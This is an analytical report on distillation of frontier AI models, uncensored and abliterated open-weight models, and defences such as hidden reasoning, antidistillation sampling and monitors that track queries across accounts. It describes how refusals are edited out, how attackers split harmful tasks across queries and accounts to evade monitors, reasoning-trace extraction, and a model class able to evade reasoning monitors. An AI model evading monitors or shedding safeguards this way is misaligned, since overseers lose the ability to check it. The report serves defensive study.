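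The providers found the campaigns by looking across accounts. The signs Anthropic lists are massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts and content that is especially valuable for training. Its example is a request for careful data analysis, which seems harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company that wants to copy a frontier model's general ability can hardly avoid producing this pattern, because it needs examples of many kinds of work and has to start again whenever a better model comes out, as MiniMax did within a day.

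Someone who wants to train a model in a single skill needs far less data. Kaunismaa and colleagues used 5,000 examples in most of their chemistry experiments, while the February campaigns collected 3,200 times as many exchanges. On its busiest day, Alibaba collected 5,000 exchanges about every two and a half minutes.

The difference is probably larger in tokens. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. If chemistry examples averaged 2,000 tokens, an assumption made here for illustration, the whole chemistry dataset would contain 10 million tokens, and the February campaigns would have collected 15,000 to 40,000 times as many.

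Providers that look for high volume can therefore detect a company copying general capability far more easily than a small group seeking one dangerous skill, so this method protects their commercial lead better than it protects people from chemical weapons. Ten times as much data as the chemistry researchers collected would still be only 0.3% of the February total. A provider might notice that a group asks only about one branch of chemistry, but a university course or a specialist firm does that too.

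### How much distillation contributes to Chinese models

Estimates of what the companies gained from distillation range from some benefit to most of their progress. The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". Anthropic wrote in February that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities from American models. Helen Toner, who leads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, was more cautious. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she accepted that there was strong evidence of distillation and that it clearly helps, but thought it unlikely to be the sole or even primary reason Chinese companies keep up. She considered several other factors at least as important,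 including Chinese researchers' own inventiveness.

CNAS infers large benefits from large-scale collection, arguing mainly that capable firms in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't invest so much in something that didn't benefit them. This shows only that the companies expected to gain more than they spent, not that they gained a lot. If collecting answers costs little compared with training a model, even a modest improvement would justify the expense.

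CNAS also cites a Fudan University researcher who said that Chinese AI companies must stop relying on shortcuts, and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that the practice is widespread. These remarks are evidence that companies distil, but not of how much they benefit. CNAS cites Epoch AI's benchmark measurements as well, but those concerned openly distilled models. It also argues that developers in China may depend more on frontier models for expert-written training data because fewer firms there sell it. That is reasonable, but it would apply equally to a developer that distilled its own larger models.

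In the same paper, CNAS overstates how the quantities compare. It writes that the tokens in Anthropic's February report, even divided among the three companies, exceed "by orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole fine-tuning dataset of DeepSeek's R1. A third of 150 to 400 billion is 50 to 133 billion, which is 8 to 21 times 6.4 billion, or about one order of magnitude. The companies also didn't take equal shares. At Lambert's rate per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.4 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset.

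In the best-known argument on the other side, Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, observes that DeepSeek made far fewer exchanges than Moonshot or MiniMax yet builds some of China's most powerful models. DeepSeek's distillation may have been closer to ordinary industry practice. Elon Musk testified in court that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally distil one another's models.

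The figure of 150,000 exchanges in Sokhansanj's argument is out of date. Anthropic's September report shows that in 14 days in July, the month Sokhansanj's article appeared, Anthropic counted about 80 times as many exchanges from DeepSeek as in its whole February report. The 150,000 also covered only what Anthropic detected on its own service, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek used GPT, Gemini and Grok as well. However, collection in July can't explain models that were already out by then, such as DeepSeek's V4 Flash. Sokhansanj's broader question, whether distillation drives progress near the frontier or contributes only marginally, remains open.

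Even a complete count of exchanges wouldn't show how much they helped a student model, because a frontier model's grade on a single answer to a very hard task could help the student more than pages of easy text.

A proper measurement would compare two versions of the same model. Let D again be the answers collected from the frontier model, and O everything else the company trains on. The contribution of distillation is then

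C(T(W, O + D)) − C(T(W, O)),

where T(W, O + D) is the model after training on both, and C is now a score on general tasks. Outsiders can measure only the first term, by testing the model that the company released. The second belongs to a model trained without the frontier model's answers, which the company has no commercial reason to build. CNAS explains why nobody else can build it either. The starting model and the company's other data are private, and the collected answers are scattered across the services that supplied them. Even with all three, a full-scale comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI projects that such training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. The result might also be out of date by the time it was ready, since companies keep changing how they use the teacher.

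Benchmark scores don't resolve the difficulty. Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of practical programming, than on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. This pattern would be expected if programming skill is easier to distil, but CNAS concedes that it would also be expected if Chinese companies had put their limited resources into programming because it makes money.

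Providers are well placed to run a smaller test because they have records of many of the answers collected from their services. They could train an open-weight model on those answers and publish the change in its scores. Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in coding, reasoning and similar work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, study the matter, including whether existing open-weight models could provide the same help.

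### Commercial copying and catastrophic misuse

The companies named in these reports make general-purpose products, and most of the answers they collected involved programming, reasoning and office work. None of the reports describes anyone collecting a frontier model's answers to build an uncensored model for a catastrophic purpose.

The nearest case involves cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, tried to collect frontier models' solutions to hacking exercises. It tried Fable first but gave up because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff then used another American company's leading model, with the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly grading the results, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. Fable's safeguards therefore helped somewhat in a field they covered directly, but Zhipu could use other models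 instead. Zhipu may have wanted these skills for ordinary reasons, since finding software flaws is also defensive work with a large market.

Anthropic considers commercial copying dangerous. It wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer", but it published no test of the models in question to support the firmer wording. In September it also reported that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. This fits the chemistry experiment and OpenAI's work on reasoning traces, but Anthropic published no measurements for this claim either. The White House is also concerned about safeguards that have little to do with weapons. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports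 that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that distillation can strip away guardrails that keep a model's answers ideologically neutral.

All of these companies have money at stake. Chinese open-weight models compete with theirs at low prices. At a briefing that also covered distillation, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected the idea that such models would undercut his company, Semafor reports. Anthropic used its February post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same competitors. The providers can observe the traffic, and their financial interest is hardly a reason to suspect that they invented it. It is a better reason to doubt their claims about the traffic's effect on rival models or public safety, which they mostly can't observe.

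The absence of a catastrophic case is only mildly reassuring, because a company is much easier to notice than a small group. People whose requests a frontier model refuses may also have simpler options than training their own model. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life scientists, some of them at military institutions, covert access to Claude. Its developers had set it up to use another company's more permissive model for biology requests that Claude would refuse.

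## What the models already in circulation show

In 2023, hobbyists made the first well-known uncensored models trained on a frontier model's answers. Community developers were already turning Meta's open-weight Llama into chat models by training it on answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals, so the new models learned to refuse too. The developer Eric Hartford retrained several of these models on the same kind of data with the refusals removed. The retrained models answered requests that ChatGPT declined, even though ChatGPT had written most of the data he used.

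In *Uncensored Models*, Hartford accepts that refusals are good in a public chatbot, but gives four reasons for wanting models without them. Each country, political party and religion should be able to have a model with its own values instead of OpenAI's. Refusals get in the way of legitimate uses, such as writing novels about murderers, erotic role-play and research. Software running on someone's own computer should do what that person asks. And a developer who wants to add different rules needs to start from a model that has none.

 

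Hartford also defends curiosity, writing that wanting to know how to make a bomb is completely different from making one. That is true of people, but a model gives the same answer to someone who is curious and someone who plans to build a bomb. Hartford had also tried to remove "biased" answers, and one reader objected that someone has to decide which answers are biased, so the result might lean another way.

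These models are better evidence about willingness to comply than about capability. Gudibande and colleagues found in the same year that broad conversational data taught student models ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge, and Hartford's data was mostly of this kind. The models also retained some reluctance. On the card for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, the model's maker wrote that Llama has ethical beliefs of its own, so no model built on it is "truly uncensored".

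### Counting altered models

Most people who want a model without refusals can now download an open-weight chat model and edit its parameters directly, a method known as abliteration. They no longer need ChatGPT's answers as training data. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, describes free tools that can do the editing automatically in minutes.

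Several people have counted the models without safeguards on Hugging Face. Sokhansanj (2025) ran the most detailed search for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, MIT safety researcher Casper (2025) used a simpler search that anybody could repeat. Stokel-Walker (2026) gives the newest figure in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

| Source | Date of count | What was counted | Number |
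|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories matching any of 18 search terms | 8,608 |
| Casper | November 2025 | Models found under "uncensored" or "abliterated" | about 7,000 |
| WYSU | May 2026 | Abliterated models only | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | over 6,500 |

The searches differed too much to show a trend, although the numbers appear to fall and then level off. NPR made the only like-for-like comparison. It put the number of abliterated models at about 600 in 2024, so the number increased roughly tenfold in two years.

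Sokhansanj's total is probably too high as a count of uncensored models. The search terms included "roleplay", and many role-play models have not had their refusals removed. They also included "freed", and one of the ten accounts with the most downloads is FreedomIntelligence, so some models may be in the dataset because of their owner's name. The total counts repositories, or folders of model files, and the same model often appears in several, compressed to different sizes. One account held 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories. However, a keyword search misses altered models whose names contain none of the search terms.

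Downloads give a better idea of scale. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across the whole dataset, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one ordinary Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Models uploaded by five accounts received about 61% of the dataset's downloads. The number of downloads differs from the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times, and one downloaded copy can serve thousands of people if someone runs it as a service.

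The most common size was about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good home graphics card. The best open-weight models are far larger. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the 3-trillion-parameter class, roughly 370 times that size. The claim that open-weight models are only months behind the frontier refers to models of Kimi's size, and most of the uncensored models in Sokhansanj's dataset are much weaker. The difference matters less to anyone who can rent hardware. SC Media (2026) also reports that one company now sells online access to altered versions of large models, a service aimed at security testers.

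### What people use them for

These models run on private computers, so nobody has a good record of how people use them, and NPR's examples are anecdotes. Several users of the social network X said they had generated pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a crime forum, a user who wanted help with scam calls received a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. NPR also heard about legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks.

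Casper's clearest example of harm comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, which reports that offenders favour open models for generating sexual images of children. This evidence is about image models and doesn't apply to language models trained on a chatbot's text.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops one of the removal tools, gives reasons much like Hartford's. Weidmann told NPR that a very small number of companies decides what is acceptable, and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would make their power permanent. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at a counterterrorism research centre, worries less about the information the models provide than about the encouragement they give. Some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further.

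Unaltered models aren't a fully safe baseline either. In a pilot benchmark reported in CTC at West Point's *Guardrails Under Test*, almost a third of AI models' responses to requests for help preparing terrorist activity gave meaningful uplift despite the models' guardrails. The benchmark graded what the models wrote, not whether anyone could have used it to carry out an attack.

### Edited models and distilled models

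An abliterated model and an uncensored successor can behave the same way, but abliteration only removes refusals, while distillation can also add knowledge. Counting the two kinds separately would help in judging how much frontier models contribute to the uncensored models in circulation.

The available data only partly allow this. According to NPR, a research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha found that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumber those altered by other methods. Sokhansanj didn't sort the 8,608 repositories by method, but tested 20 altered models, 15 of which have "abliterated" in their names. The groups overlap, though, since one of the 15 is an edited version of a model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. An edited model's name also doesn't indicate how its original developer trained it. If Anthropic is right that Zhipu and Moonshot trained on Claude's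 answers, every edited copy of the resulting models is an uncensored successor too, whatever its name.

Sokhansanj gave the 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones about 50 harmful requests, and a language model graded the answers. The altered models complied with 74.1% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 18.8%. Compliance among the altered models ranged from 35% to 96% and had no clear relation to size. The test measured compliance but not accuracy, so a small model could score highly with useless answers.

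Four of the models are versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, which makes a closer comparison possible.

| Version of Qwen2.5 14B | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Alibaba's own chat model | 4% |
| Alibaba's chat model, refusals edited out | 67% |
| DeepSeek's model, trained on R1's outputs | 41% |
| DeepSeek's model, altered to remove refusals | 59% |

DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen's pre-trained base model, which had not gone through the refusal training that brought compliance down to 4% in Alibaba's chat model. The distilled model's 41% compliance could therefore reflect R1's outputs, the missing refusal training, or both, and these results don't separate the two effects. They do show that a distilled model can reach the public with weak refusals even when nobody set out to uncensor it, and that direct editing produced a more compliant model than this distillation did.

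The same caution applies to large developers' models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the model's performance on safeguards and security as "mixed". Anthropic accuses Z.ai (Zhipu) of distillation, but this finding doesn't establish that distillation was the cause. A developer can also end up with weak safeguards because it spent little on refusal training, tested mainly in Chinese, or disagreed with American companies about what to refuse. Tang and Yen used a suitable method to restore most of their student models' refusals after distillation, so a developer whose distilled model refuses little has usually had a chance to fix it.

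### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, before publishing the parameters. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

Refusals would have been little use here, because anyone can edit them out. Stokel-Walker found that within a week of Moonshot publishing the parameters, a Hugging Face user was advertising an "unrestricted" version. Removing training data is more robust, because editing a model to refuse less doesn't teach it what it never learned.

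The effect was modest, however. Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points over the previous model, and with it the score rose by 48. Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement:

(90.5 − 81) / (90.5 − 33) ≈ 17%.

Failures doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passes about four times out of five. Hacking draws heavily on ordinary programming skills, and Moonshot could hardly remove those from a model it sells to programmers.

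Studies of filtering training data have had mixed results, which seem to depend on the subject. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another in which it had little effect on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They suggest that removing a whole scientific field works better than removing a niche topic. They list hacking as an open question because it is so closely tied to defensive security, and a 9.5-point drop is consistent with that uncertainty.

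### How much a frontier teacher adds

If people can already download strong uncensored models, they may have little reason to put effort into distilling a frontier model. Whether they do depends on the gap between open and closed models, and on what the open models would be like without distillation.

Most measurements put the gap at three to seven months. Raschka's figure for the best open-weight model is at the low end, and Epoch AI's figure for cybersecurity is at the high end. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

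Epoch AI found that open models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability, but CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2. That model, released in June 2026, matched a December 2025 model in general capability and a February 2026 model in cybersecurity. The gap evidently depends on the test as well as the subject.

On these figures, a frontier teacher adds little. Someone who wants a capable model without refusals can edit the best open-weight one and have what the closed frontier offered a few months ago. Stokel-Walker reports that when Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September, it wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, it complied with every harmful request after its restrictions were removed, which did not require querying Claude. Someone who still wants a teacher can use an open-weight model. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes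 Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for its own model. Even perfect protection of closed models would therefore delay a patient attacker only by months.

The case for a larger contribution starts with the hardest tasks, where a few months can matter greatly. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the leading American models averaged 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The later steps are longer and need more specialist knowledge, so the real gap is larger than these averages suggest. The agencies still judged Kimi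 K3 able to attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, given instructions and access to the network.

What a closed teacher adds is the difference between two students:

C(T(W, D₁)) − C(T(W, D₂)),

where D₁ holds a frontier model's answers, D₂ holds answers to the same questions from the best open-weight model, and C is again the score on dangerous tasks. Kaunismaa and colleagues didn't measure this, since their open-weight teacher was no stronger than its student. They did compare closed teachers of different ages. Answers from Claude 4 Opus closed about 32 points more of the gap than answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is about eleven months older, a difference of roughly 3 points a month. If that rate held, a lead of three to seven months would be worth about 9 to 21 points. The estimate is crude, as it rests on two teachers and one student, but it suggests that the lead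 would be noticeable in a student and smaller than the benefit of having a good teacher at all.

A second difficulty is that distillation may already have narrowed the gap. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind today but would be nine months behind if their developers had never trained on frontier models' answers. Distillation would then have narrowed the gap by five months, yet anyone who looked only at today's gap would conclude that it adds little. The nine-month figure is invented, and the true one is unknown for the same reasons that the Chinese companies' gains are so hard to measure.

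People have drawn opposite conclusions from the models' test results. The White House claimed in its April memo that distilled models don't fully match the original's performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing GLM 5.1's cybersecurity skills. If a distilled model beats the original at something, its developer must have added something of its own. The Decoder, by contrast, suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did poorly at exploiting software flaws. That is possible, since Anthropic's safeguards make Claude's answers less useful in that field, but a developer with less computing power or less interest in hacking would get the same result.

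How much a collector gains by using a frontier model instead of an open-weight one also varies by field. In programming, a collector can choose among several strong open-weight teachers. In a field where open-weight developers have removed data, those teachers would be less useful, and a frontier model's answers would be more valuable to a collector. If other developers follow Moonshot and remove dangerous material more thoroughly, their own models will be safer to publish, but collectors will have more reason to copy closed frontier models.

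## Tests of defences, from the single answer to the whole campaign

Making classifiers stricter is a poor defence against distillation. In the chemistry experiment, a system that refused almost every harmless question made no visible difference to what the student learned. Providers and academics have therefore tried making each answer less useful as training data, analysing a user's queries together, searching for coordinated accounts and checking who the customers are. Developers of open-weight models can also leave hazardous material out of the models that collectors would use as students.

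Much of this work responds to large campaigns like those Anthropic reported in February. A defence that works well against them may barely affect a small group that wants one dangerous skill.

### Hiding the reasoning

OpenAI tests how often attackers can get its models to reveal their hidden reasoning traces. 日本時事新聞 reports that the average success rate in these internal tests fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Those rates are for reasoning from earlier requests in a conversation. An automatically generated news summary, DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), adds that the rate for the current request fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, and that the tests used six attacking models.

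OpenAI trained the newer model to resist extraction, but it also put classifiers on inputs and outputs and changed how its service stores conversations. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that classifiers now check what the model sends to outside software tools, and that the service discards hidden reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. Training alone may therefore not explain the fall.

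A success rate of 0.2% isn't zero, and a collector can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, collecting N traces takes about N / s attempts. For 5,000 traces, the size of most datasets in the chemistry experiment, that gives:

| Success rate | Attempts needed for 5,000 traces |
|---|---|
| 54.0% | 9,300 |
| 22.9% | 21,800 |
| 0.9% | 556,000 |
| 0.2% | 2.5 million |

If the lowest rate, 0.2%, holds in practice, a small group would have to send as many requests as a large company to get its traces, and would be much easier to notice. But that rate is an average over OpenAI's own tests, and could still include one method that works fairly often. A collector who found that method would use only that one.

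The bigger limitation is that a collector may not need the traces. The chemistry students improved on ordinary answers, which OpenAI's defence does not change. Anthropic has measured how much the traces help in programming, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report by 许 on a Chinese financial news site. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. That 8.6-point gap matters a great deal to a company trying to match the frontier, but less to someone satisfied with a student that passes seven tasks in ten, although that student presumably had much of its programming skill beforehand.

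Hiding reasoning also disadvantages honest customers. O'Shei argues that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous system has done. The reasoning is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, so without it a faulty process may run longer, perhaps until it does something destructive.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also regards a model's reasoning as a potentially richer signal for monitoring than its actions and final outputs alone. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning a core research goal. So OpenAI keeps this check for itself, while its customers and outside auditors have to rely on summaries or on what OpenAI tells them.

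How much they lose depends on how accurately the traces reflect the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra had become better at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and that models of its class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, so even a full trace could mislead an auditor. However, that finding comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and an imperfect trace can still expose an ordinary mistake. Giving exact traces only to vetted auditors would still allow some checking, if the auditors kept the traces secret.

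### Altering the answers

A provider could also show the reasoning but word it so that a student model learns little from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. At most points in a text, a model has several acceptable next tokens, and the method makes the teacher favour the ones that would most harm a student trained on them.

The provider doesn't know which student the collector will train, so it uses a small model as a stand-in. It makes a second copy of the stand-in and shifts the copy's parameters slightly in the direction that makes it worse at a chosen task, such as mathematics. For each possible next token w, it then calculates

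Δ(w) = [log q′(w) − log q(w)] / ε,

where q is the probability that the stand-in gives to the token, q′ the probability from the worsened copy, and ε the size of the shift. If Δ(w) is positive, the worsened copy likes the token more than the original does, so training on that token would push a student towards being worse. In a simplified version, the teacher then chooses each token with a probability proportional to

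p(w) · e^(λΔ(w)),

where p is the teacher's usual probability and λ sets the strength of the defence. For example, suppose the teacher would normally choose between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and λΔ is 0 for the more likely token and 1 for the other. The weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × 2.72 ≈ 1.09, so the teacher now chooses the less likely token about 64% of the time. With λ at 0, it writes as usual.

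Savani and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher on two sets of mathematics problems. The teacher could still get 70% of the answers right while writing traces that left the student worse than before training. Simply making the teacher's choices more random could do the same damage only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. The stand-in was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model, so the provider doesn't have to guess the student's model family correctly.

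Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, used further reinforcement learning to build the defence into the teacher model. In tests on mathematics, factual questions and instruction-following, the altered teachers kept their performance, while the performance of students trained on their outputs collapsed.

Customers would notice some problems that the teacher's accuracy doesn't measure. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that antidistillation sampling can produce reasoning that starts in English, in response to an English question, switches into another language partway through, and still ends in the right answer. Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, describe broken syntax and chains of repetition, which make users trust the model less and let a collector see that the text has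 been altered. A customer who reads the reasoning to check on an agent might be better off with an honest summary than with a full trace that the provider has deliberately damaged.

Hartman and colleagues therefore limit how detectable the changes are and concentrate them on the sentences that most influence the model's answer. Their method consistently hindered distillation with teachers of 7 and 12 billion parameters and students of 1 to 3 billion. It is still unclear whether it would work on a frontier model, whose customers ask about all kinds of subjects.

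Most tests of these defences use weak opponents. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that researchers usually test them on a collector who trains on every released answer equally, as the defence assumes. Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that look effective at first fail against a collector who adapts. The newest method, in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), changes the style of the teacher's reasoning. It still worked after an older rewriting program paraphrased that reasoning, but a collector today would have much better tools.

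In principle, altered answers could protect against a small dataset as well as a large one, because every answer would contain the damaging changes. The provider can also choose which skill to protect, such as hazardous chemistry instead of mathematics. But Savani and colleagues tested only mathematics, where the teacher can word a long solution in many ways. A short factual answer about a chemical reaction leaves much less room for rewording, and a chemist needs it to be clear as well as correct.

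### Detectors that remember earlier queries

If individually harmless answers become dangerous in combination, a detector should probably judge them together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on attackers who split a dangerous task into queries that each look harmless.

The researchers first needed new questions, because weak models can already answer many of those in existing safety tests, and frontier models rarely refuse the harder ones. They had a model write 4,800 candidates and kept those that strong models could answer, safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong. Only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions met all three criteria.

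The detectors had to distinguish queries derived from these refused questions from similar queries derived from questions that frontier models answer. Brown and colleagues measured them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Llama Guard 3, an open-weight safeguard classifier with 8 billion parameters, scored only 0.60 on individual split-up queries. Training it on examples of the same attack raised this to 0.76, still well below the 0.89 it reached on ordinary attempts to trick a model into answering.

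The group then extended the detectors to use each user's query history. The system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious queries from a history of 10 to 400, and a model assessed them together.

| Model that judged the user | AUC without memory | AUC with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, with extra training | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The larger model gained far more, presumably because it was better at identifying what the queries had in common. This suggests that today's much stronger models would do even better. The memory also adds little overhead, since it stores a few queries per user and needs one extra model call. However, false alarms rose sharply for every detector when harmful queries were only a small share of a user's traffic.

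The test also assumes that the provider can link all of a user's queries to one person. That may be reasonable for a small group with a single account, but it excludes the campaigns in the providers' reports, which used thousands of accounts.

Even with a single account, distillation may be harder to detect than the attacks in this test. Each harmful query in the test was derived from a specific dangerous question, so its wording may have kept some trace of that question. Someone collecting ordinary chemistry answers doesn't start from a dangerous question, so the detector would have to rely on the choice of subject alone.

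### Monitoring across accounts

A later paper covers attackers who use several accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor gives each new conversation a score for how suspicious it looks.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and places it in a group with similar conversations from other accounts.
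3. Each group keeps its most suspicious members, so that several moderately suspicious conversations can add up to a warning.
4. When a group has enough evidence, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

Only a few requests reach the fourth step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay. The group tested the monitor on simulated traffic that mixed hacking exercises with harmless work by coding agents and web assistants. The table compares the monitor with a standard one that reads one conversation at a time.

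| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The new monitor did better at both ratios. In another comparison at 100 to 1, it caught 85.0% of attacks while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations, whereas the standard monitor refused 9.01% to catch as many. But performance was much worse at 100 to 1 than at 10 to 1, and the group found that the new monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. On a real service, harmless conversations probably outnumber harmful ones by far more than 100 to 1.

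Six people then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked, and the group used the results to improve it. The monitor also caught people who tried variations of the same trick from different accounts. The group still says the monitor doesn't solve the problem, because a determined attacker can hide some of the evidence.

These figures don't transfer directly to distillation. The group counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. One refusal can ruin a hack, because the hacker may need every step to succeed, but a collector who loses one answer out of 5,000 still has a dataset. To stop distillation, the provider has to respond to the refusal by investigating and closing the related accounts before the collector has enough answers.

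### False alarms among a million accounts

Collectors are rare among a provider's customers, and this makes even an accurate detector produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts are collecting answers for distillation. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It finds 90 collectors and flags 9,999 innocent accounts, so the share of flagged accounts that deserve it is

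90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out about 111 innocent customers for each collector. If employees reviewed the accounts instead, at 15 minutes each, they would need about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. The detector would have to flag only about one in 11,000 innocent accounts to reduce the number wrongly flagged to 90.

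A second check can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the provider applies another detector with the same error rates to the flagged accounts, and the two detectors' errors are independent. That leaves 81 collectors and about 100 innocent accounts, so nearly half of the accounts still flagged belong to collectors. Real detectors would share many of their errors, however. For example, both could wrongly flag a university laboratory that asks thousands of similar chemistry questions.

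Large campaigns are easier to trace than small groups because investigators can use some of the accounts to find others. If one company runs 100 accounts, they are likely to share payment details or send similar prompts, so finding a few can lead investigators to the rest. If the accounts belong to 100 unrelated people, finding one doesn't help investigators find the others.

### Anthropic's measures against campaigns

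Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new defences have cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90% to 99%. The report came out on 12 October, a month after the counts that totalled about 190 million exchanges.

Anthropic's measurement is narrower than "data" suggests. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before. A tenfold reduction is 90% and a hundredfold one is 99%, so this appears to be the same result. It concerns Claude's hidden reasoning and doesn't show that collectors get fewer ordinary answers.

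许 describes three layers of defence. First, Anthropic has restricted who can use stored reasoning. On its newer models, for example, accounts created after 31 August can't edit the history of a conversation, and older models can't read the newer models' reasoning. Second, a two-stage classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Third, Anthropic tightens usage limits on accounts that keep trying, and since 24 September it has charged customers for requests that its most accurate safeguards block.

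Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of an attack starting. OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to DoNews. These figures don't show what share of the collectors was caught, because they don't include the number of accounts that escaped notice.

The 90% to 99% figure has the same problem. Anthropic's count would fall if some collectors had switched to methods it doesn't detect, even though they were still getting the data. Others may have moved to a different provider, which would help Anthropic but not the industry as a whole. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can switch to a less protected model, and urges other developers and hosting services to adopt similar defences.

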